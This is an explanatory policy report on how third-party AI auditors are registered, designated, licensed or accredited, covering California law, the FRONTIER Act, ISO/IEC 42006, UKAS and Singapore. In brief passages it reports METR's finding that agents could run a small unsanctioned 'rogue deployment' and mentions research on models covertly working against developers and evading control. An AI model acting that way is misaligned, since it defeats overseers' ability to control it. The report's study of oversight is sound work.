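# Accreditation and removal of third-party AI auditors, and how trust lists handle conflicts of interest

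## Who audits AI companies, and who decides which auditors count

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that assesses an AI system, or the practices of the company that develops it, and reports a conclusion that others rely on. Auditors who mainly test models are usually called evaluators. The company being assessed is the auditee. Relying parties are those who act on the auditor's conclusion without checking it, such as a regulator, an insurer setting a premium, or a hospital buying software.

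Relying parties can seldom check an audit themselves, because much of the evidence is confidential and few buyers have the skills to judge it. They also can't infer much from the word "audit". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Citing earlier research, the paper adds that practices labeled "AI audits" often lack independent oversight.

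A relying party therefore tends to fall back on a trust list, a maintained list of organisations whose assessments it will accept. A body called the list keeper must admit auditors to the list, monitor them and remove the bad ones, so the relying party depends on the list keeper's judgement as well as the auditor's. Web browsers have long worked this way. A browser confirms a website's identity with a digital certificate issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. The browser's maker decides which authorities its software trusts, and most users have never looked at the list.

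### The chain of reliance

An audit backed by a trust list involves four parties. The auditee gives the auditor access to its systems, records and staff. The auditor examines them and issues a conclusion. The list keeper vouches for the auditor, normally without examining the auditee again. The relying party reads the conclusion, sees that the auditor is on the list, and acts. Things can go wrong with each party. For example, an auditee can hold back evidence, an auditor can miss a fault or soften its report, and a list keeper can leave a poor auditor on the list for years.

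In a recent audit, one role in the chain was unfilled. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information for its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active company investigation.

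An insurer that wants to rely on the second conclusion cannot repeat the work, because it has neither the models nor the internal information. It can read METR's methods and disclosures and ask others about METR's reputation. But when the report came out, there was no recognised list of auditors that the insurer could check for METR's name.

### Four kinds of recognition

List keepers can recognise an auditor in four main ways, which differ in how much the list keeper checks and in what an unrecognised auditor may still do. As a hypothetical example, a firm called Northgate, with 25 staff, has assessed an AI system that a hospital group is thinking of buying.

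Registration means that a firm has been listed after supplying required information, without anyone judging its competence. California's new registry of evaluators is an example. If Northgate is only registered, the hospital group learns that the firm exists, who is responsible for it, and whatever else the register requires firms to disclose, such as owners or major clients, but nothing about the quality of its work.

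Designation is official recognition that an auditor meets published criteria, though auditors may also work without it. If Northgate is designated, the hospital group can infer that an official body compared it with the criteria and was satisfied. How informative this is depends on the criteria and on whether the officials looked at finished audits or only at an application form. The hospital group can't infer anything about Northgate's undesignated rivals, who may be just as good and may never have applied.

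A licence is official permission that an auditor must have to carry out certain audits. If Northgate is licensed, the hospital group knows that the firm may lawfully do the work and has met the licensing body's minimum standard, but not how far the firm exceeds it. Because unlicensed firms are shut out, the list keeper's errors also do more harm. If it sets the minimum too high, auditees may find no lawful auditor with time to take them on.

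Accreditation is a finding by an authorised body that an auditor is competent and impartial under a published standard. It is the most informative status for a buyer who cares about skill, because the body has examined the firm's methods, staff and safeguards. Accreditation covers only a defined scope, so Northgate might be accredited to test resistance to cyberattack but not to judge medical advice, which is the part the hospitals care about. It also does not guarantee that each report is sound, since Northgate may have had too little time with this system or seen only what the developer chose to show.

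The categories can overlap, for instance if a government makes accreditation a condition of a licence. People also use the terms loosely. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments recognise "independent verification organisations" to test AI companies against safety criteria, and CNBC (2026) described this as licensing. A California law and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also use the term "independent verification organisations" for the auditors they would recognise. The kind of recognition a law creates depends on what the list keeper checks and what an auditor off the list may not do, rather than on the name the law uses.

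All four are statements about the auditor. Certification of a product or a company is a statement that the audited system, or the developer's way of managing risk, meets a standard. If Northgate certifies the hospital group's system, that is Northgate's own conclusion, separate from a list keeper's opinion of Northgate. Readers of sales material can easily confuse the two. A developer's brochure can truthfully advertise assessment "by an accredited auditor" even if the auditor found serious faults.

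### The market in late 2026

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen AI auditing organisations worldwide. The best known are small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The field also includes commercial start-ups and a few large consultancies.

METR has grown fast. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts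 of free access to their models. Related nonprofits have also attracted large donations. Epoch AI, which mainly researches trends in AI, received $22.7 million from one funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

Among the commercial firms, Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how models perform on industry-specific tasks. CNBC reported that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The consultancy Accenture entered the field in September through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Faculty staff will work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for that work directly and has acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

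These are small numbers beside AI companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, and the same few names keep coming up. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, the company announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of labour:

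- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and of monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

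Goodfire's task is closer to consulting than to an audit for outsiders. METR took on its two assessments in the same autumn that it published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Removing one or two of these organisations from a trust list would noticeably reduce the world's supply of AI auditors.

### The September 2026 accord

Demand jumped that autumn for political reasons. After a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the accord calls for at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls,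 an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of later legislation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

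The six companies later set dates, agreeing on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors still have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

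In effect, each signatory keeps its own list of auditors. It can hire METR, a consultancy, or an unknown firm and still meet the December deadline. OpenAI chose its four assessors itself and presents them as part of its compliance with the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but objects that their access falls short of an earlier promise.

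A government that decides which auditors count might turn away capable ones for reasons unrelated to their competence. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ideological leanings, particularly many reviewers' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

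### The case for accreditation and an auditor of auditors

The fullest proposal for a shared list keeper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), predates the accord. Its argument starts from confidentiality. Companies have good reasons to keep many safety details secret, so publishing more cannot by itself show that a system is safe, and outsiders are right to doubt companies' assessments of themselves. An independent auditor therefore has to inspect the companies from the inside.

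Brundage and colleagues recommend private auditors under public oversight. Authorities would set minimum requirements for independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and impose consequences for negligent or misleading work. Brundage and colleagues do not want governments to do most of the auditing themselves, because public agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry, and giving them the whole job would concentrate power over AI in one institution. They also worry about a purely private market, where companies can shop for a favourable opinion and auditors can cut corners if the rules for auditors are too loose. Rules that are too rigid would turn audits into box-ticking against standards that take years to update, while AI changes within months.

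The same paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a review of one system over weeks or a few months that relies heavily on information the company supplies, and AAL-4 is continuous verification meant to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable and AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, and it recommended AAL-2 (months of work, with internal documents and staff interviews) as the near-term goal for the leading developers. A buyer needs to know the level of an audit as well as the auditor's status, because an accredited firm may have carried out only an AAL-1 review.

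Their accreditation programme would start with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and add specialist endorsements in areas such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation based on their staff's credentials and their systems for managing quality. To bring more people into the field, the programme would also let people without accreditation do limited technical work on an audit and let academic researchers train as auditors.

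An accredited auditor can still do poor work, so Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the US. The new body would set standards, subject to final government approval, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access and comparing the results. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, to keep any one government from capturing it. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board seats.

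Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom. The first three would be natural applicants for accreditation, and Fathom campaigns for laws of this kind. Any entry requirement that favors existing firms therefore deserves close scrutiny. These ties do little to weaken the case for inspection and revocation, which would bind the same firms.

The state of evaluation science is a more serious difficulty. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. An accrediting body can test an auditor only against methods that exist. For now, it could probably judge an auditor's independence, honest reporting and care with evidence much better than it could judge whether the auditor's tests predict how a model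 will behave in use.

Brundage and colleagues expect the necessary laws to take time. Meanwhile, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors, including a measure of how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

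## Registers, designations and licences in American AI law

On 9 September 2026, California enacted AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a designation for them. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would create a licence. The three differ most in what an applicant has to show. AB 1405 requires a firm to describe its methods. SB 813 will require it to meet criteria that the state has yet to write. The FRONTIER Act would require it to persuade a federal official that its methods are good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

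### Registration under AB 1405

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires each auditor that registers to supply:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it carries out audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
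- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

The operating procedure is the most useful item for a buyer. A hospital group considering Northgate, the hypothetical 25-person firm, could compare its procedure with a rival's and see whether Northgate has evidence that its tests work. But Northgate may redact trade secrets, and it has to explain accuracy claims only if it makes them. It doesn't have to name its owners, funders or clients. The statute also lists no grounds for rejecting a complete application.

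Registration is nevertheless compulsory for "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering. AB 1405 therefore bars unregistered firms from this work, as a licensing law would, even if they are competent. But registering is easy, and an incompetent firm can do it by filing the right documents.

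How many audits this covers depends on what other California laws require of AI companies. SB 53, the state's main law on the most capable models, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The definition would appear to cover an outside audit of the controls a developer uses to comply with SB 53, even if the developer commissioned it voluntarily. METR's study of rogue deployments, or an audit for the White House accord, would probably fall outside the definition unless it also examined controls that California law requires.

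Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and put together a team with the skills the audit needs. Their reports must describe the scope, the results, any shortcomings, anything within the scope that the auditors did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The report goes to the auditee, and the statute doesn't require anyone to publish it, so an insurer or customer will see the section on gaps only if the auditee chooses to share it.

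The agency must also prominently display a statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. Registered firms must show their registration numbers on all advertising for covered audits but need not include the disclaimer, so a buyer could easily mistake the number for a state endorsement.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a register without standards invites poor audits. This is a fair description of the entry test, since the agency does not judge a firm's competence before listing it, but it is less fair to the law as a whole. *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, described the bill as setting certain minimum standards for audits as well as enrolling auditors. The enacted law goes further by requiring registered auditors to follow any additional professional standards that the agency adopts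 on independence, competence and conduct. The agency could use that power to make the register much more demanding without new legislation. Until it does, the duty to follow industry standards will be weakest where AI evaluation has no settled standards.

Licensed accountants must register like everyone else, but AB 1405 deems them to satisfy its rules on report contents, independence and competence if they comply with the California Accountancy Act and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken AB 1405, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

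This spares accountants from following a second set of rules, and the profession has long experience of gathering evidence and documenting conclusions. But its standards were not written for testing AI models, so an accounting firm could satisfy AB 1405 by following rules that give little guidance on the technical work. A small nonprofit with more experience of testing models has to meet AB 1405's own requirements in full.

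The bill took two years to pass. It cleared the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it that August, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Cost was one issue. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected the version at the time to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 firms registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, a heavy charge for a firm of Northgate's size. The enacted law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the legislature could subsidise the register. The law also starts two years later than the 2025 version would have.

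### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 requires the same agency to develop and publish, by 1 January 2028, application requirements and criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law sets no date for the first designation.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires an applicant to submit its qualifications, information showing how it meets the criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The applicant must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. This last requirement is the main advance on AB 1405, under which the agency publishes a firm's filing without having to check it.

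The agency must consider at least four matters when it writes the criteria:

- whether the applicant assesses the risks of AI systems and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessments
- whether it has staff with sufficient technical expertise
- whether it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

The statute names these topics but sets no thresholds for them. It leaves open how much expertise is sufficient and whether an applicant must already have completed audits. A designation could end up close to accreditation or be little more than a well-documented registration.

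The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but they would be advising on who is fit to audit their employers. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to get criteria written to suit its preferred auditor, though it doesn't protect against interests that all the companies share, such as an interest in cheap, undemanding audits.

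Once designated, an IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, changes to its application information, and changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions.

SB 813 does not require any AI company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Northgate could choose not to seek designation, but it would still have to register under AB 1405 to carry out covered audits. Designation is worth having only if buyers, insurers, investors or courts take it into account.

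In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, and the injured person can reply that the audit was shallow or that the developer ignored its findings. The rule concerns the standard the audit followed and does not mention whether an IVO carried it out, so a developer might get the same benefit from a capable auditor who never sought designation.

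### How SB 813 shrank

The original bill offered developers much more. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the state Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion, and models escaping their developers' control. A designated body could have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from those that failed its requirements.

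If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. This protection would have given developers a strong commercial reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It would also have made designating a bad certifier more harmful, because people injured by a poorly certified model would have started their lawsuits at a disadvantage.

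The legislature removed the presumption and moved the power to designate auditors from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The private bodies became IVOs. In a later version, the commission would also have written the audit standards. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes minimum standards for whether a system met California's legal requirements and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded them. Buyers could have told how demanding an audit was from the standard it applied.

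The final version dropped the commission as well. It gave the work to the Government Operations Agency and replaced the two sets of standards with a duty to consult and to identify standards that others have written. The Senate approved this version 37 to 0. It provides a way to recognise expertise, but it does not promise reduced liability or create a specialist public body to define a good audit. A mistaken designation is therefore less dangerous than under the original bill, but auditors and developers also have less reason to take part.

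Executive Order N-9-26 has since brought California's deadlines forward. The agency can finish its work early because the two statutes set only the latest dates for it. However, AB 1405 fixes the start of the ban on unregistered audits at 1 January 2029, and changing that date would presumably take legislation. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report of November 2026, recommends making licensed auditors mandatory. This would also need a new law, because SB 813 expressly creates no duty to be audited.

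### Licensing under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, already contains both a duty to be audited and a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. Its financial tests combine a developer's figures with those of its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

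| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit by an auditor that needs no licence |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

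An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires that official to take account of advances in algorithms and hardware, even though such advances would be a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they can let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing.

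Unlike the IVO's assessment, the yearly audit checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The outside auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The bill doesn't assign anyone to confirm this before the audit begins. Northgate could do this work without a licence if it had people with that expertise.

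The licensed IVO would judge whether the framework itself and the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and its work would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

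This is a hard test for an auditor to apply. An evaluator may show that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but to reach the conclusion the bill requires, it would also have to estimate how often attackers would use that help, how much damage they would do, and what the model is worth to everyone else. Two competent IVOs could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the developer passed.

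#### What an applicant for a licence must show

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it would use
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carried it out
- how its methods would keep pace with changes in the models and the companies
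- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and its subcontractors.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry as a whole, and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk in the models it assessed. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise.

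The second finding would be much harder to make than any the California laws require. Under SB 813, an applicant explains its methods and an agency considers its expertise, but the FRONTIER Act would require an official to decide that the methods work. Anka Reuel's remarks to NPR suggest that the science does not yet support that much confidence. An Under Secretary who read the word "ensure" strictly might struggle to license anyone, while a loose reading would mean granting licences that implied more assurance than the auditors could provide.

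Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, or 90 days after they entered the top tier, whichever came later. The duty would therefore never begin if every applicant failed. Licensing even one small organisation with room for a client would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and they might all need an auditor before a second was licensed. The bill would ease such a shortage somewhat by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, provided that it remained responsible for the whole. Congress's audit office would also report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entering the market.

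A licence would also give the auditor legal protection. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model that a licensed IVO had assessed, people who suffered losses could not sue the IVO, except over death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few small organisations could survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, so without some protection the best evaluators might stay out of the market. But the immunity would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

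Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, argues that rules fixed in law can't keep up with AI, but that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can. Under the bill, that accountability would depend mainly on the government's power to revoke licences, because the courts would have such a small role. The case for competition also depends on whether several IVOs are licensed, and whether they compete on the quality of their work rather than on how easily they pass clients.

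### State laws and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the June draft would have pre-empted state rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act's clause has no time limit. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

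The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main targets. Illinois has the most to lose on auditing because it was the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards for frontier AI, starting in 2028.

AB 1405 and SB 813 are in a different position because AB 1405 places its duties on auditors and SB 813 expressly lets developers go without an audit. Both could probably survive under the federal bill's wording, but they would lose some of their purpose if federal law displaced the state duties that give frontier developers a reason to buy covered audits. A court might also have to decide what makes an obligation "new".

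The pre-emption clause is now the part of the bill most likely to change. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn it into a federal floor, letting states keep laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois could then presumably keep its audits wherever they gave more protection than the federal ones. Developers might have to satisfy federal and state auditing rules for the same model, and auditors might need both a federal licence and a place on a state register.

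The outline would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom had asked for a wider range of powers to make companies close gaps earlier. By 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Since then, Democrats have won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

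She may also face a competing bill. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to chair their caucus, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and would reject one that prevents states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it becomes law first.

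## Accreditation of AI auditors against published standards

Under the American laws and bills, government officials would decide which AI auditors to recognise. In most other countries, accreditation bodies do part of this work by assessing auditors against a published standard. They have long assessed laboratories, inspectors and certification bodies (auditors that issue certificates to companies meeting a standard), and several now assess AI auditors too.

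### How an auditor becomes accredited

Suppose Northgate wants to certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its AI. Northgate applies to a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and states the standard and kinds of work it wants the accreditation to cover.

The accreditor starts by reviewing Northgate's documents. NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies, does this with a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which lists the requirements clause by clause. For each requirement, the applicant names the document that meets it, and the assessors mark yes or no and add comments. From this review, the accreditor can tell that Northgate has a policy on conflicts of interest, but not whether anyone follows it.

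Assessors therefore visit the office, read staff records and interview people. They also watch Northgate's team audit a real client, which accreditors call a witnessed audit. There they can see whether the team asks for evidence or takes a manager's word. The team probably performs better than usual, because it knows someone is watching. In September 2025, UKAS was witnessing audits of AI management systems in the UK, the US, China and India.

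Once Northgate has corrected any failings, people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it. The accreditor publishes the scope of the accreditation, and work outside that scope is unaccredited even if the same staff do it.

The accreditor keeps checking the auditor after accrediting it. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, normally allows no more than two years between on-site assessments and requires a full reassessment at least every five years.

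The same standard requires accreditors themselves to be impartial and forbids them to offer consultancy or the services they accredit. Accreditors from other countries check compliance through peer evaluation. Those that pass can join an arrangement, set up by the International Accreditation Forum, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Members have reason to be strict, because a lax accreditor abroad devalues everyone's accreditations, but they also have reason to be lenient with colleagues who will later evaluate them.

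Mutual recognition should mean that an auditor needs only one accreditation. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is both the UK's national standards body and a large commercial auditor, has three for AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced that it had gained accreditation from the UK accreditor UKAS in addition to its existing Dutch accreditation, and BSI (2026) reported adding one from the American accreditor ANAB. BSI presumably expects some customers to prefer an accreditor they know.

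### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors who certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. When BSI published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, its digital director, Mark Thirlwell, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*.

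The clauses that NABCB reproduces bar an auditor from advising its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The auditor may point out a weakness during an audit but may not recommend a specific solution. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". These rules stop auditors from assessing their own work, but they let the client choose and pay the auditor.

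The standard also sets a minimum background for each auditor:

- education or professional training to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers auditing AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

These requirements favour career auditors. Someone who has audited information security for years could qualify with one year of AI-related work, but a researcher who has tested models for a decade and never audited a management system could not. The requirements are reasonable for choosing people to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they would be a poor way to choose people to test a frontier model.

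Two other clauses matter to people who rely on the certificate. Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the auditor concludes that it needs that material to audit adequately, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A hospital group that reads the certificate can therefore see that it does not certify the software the group is buying.

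### UKAS's progress and the UK roadmap

In September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and 12 more with applications under way. It granted the first accreditation to BSI that November. It has since accredited at least two others from the first group, LRQA and, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), ISOQAR. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the pilot has ended and its regular operations team now handles applications.

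The UK government decided that accreditation could not yet be the main way to raise the quality of AI assurance, a broad term that covers audits, testing and related services. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three approaches: building a profession with certification or registration for individuals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms.

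The government chose the profession and judged the other two options premature, mainly because they depend on technical standards that are few and new. Certifying a process might imply that experts agree on the right method when they do not, and might make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improves. It can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, Common Criteria certification takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the cost.

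The variety of services on offer also made accreditation difficult. The roadmap counts 524 companies in the British market, a far broader group than the few dozen auditing organisations in Freedman's estimate, and it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. However, the government thought the most feasible form of accreditation in the near term might be the kind UKAS was already giving to bodies that certify management systems.

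A consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, has the task of writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the AI auditing profession, and of mapping the information that auditors need from clients. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. It had started work by 9 June, when techUK published *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). UKAS and BSI are both members, so an accreditor is helping to design the profession alongside an auditor it accredits.

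The roadmap identified that in 2025 no organisation with the relevant UKAS accreditation was certifying people's competence in AI assurance. That gap has since narrowed. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had accredited it on 18 August to certify individual lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers can now check an individual auditor's credentials as well as the firm's, though a qualified auditor may still work for a firm that pressures its staff to please clients.

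### Singapore's accreditation of testers

Singapore accredits firms to test AI systems directly. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The programme opened on 14 October 2026 with five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, encouraged more experienced testers to apply.

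The programme covers technical testing of generative AI applications, such as a hospital's chatbot. Applicants state which testing services they offer, and the foundation checks their competence in those services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. The kit covers five key risks and explains which tests to run and how to interpret the results, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

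To accredit a firm under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. The programme's criteria do not mention independence from the companies whose systems the firm tests, so it offers less assurance of independence than ISO/IEC 42006 does.

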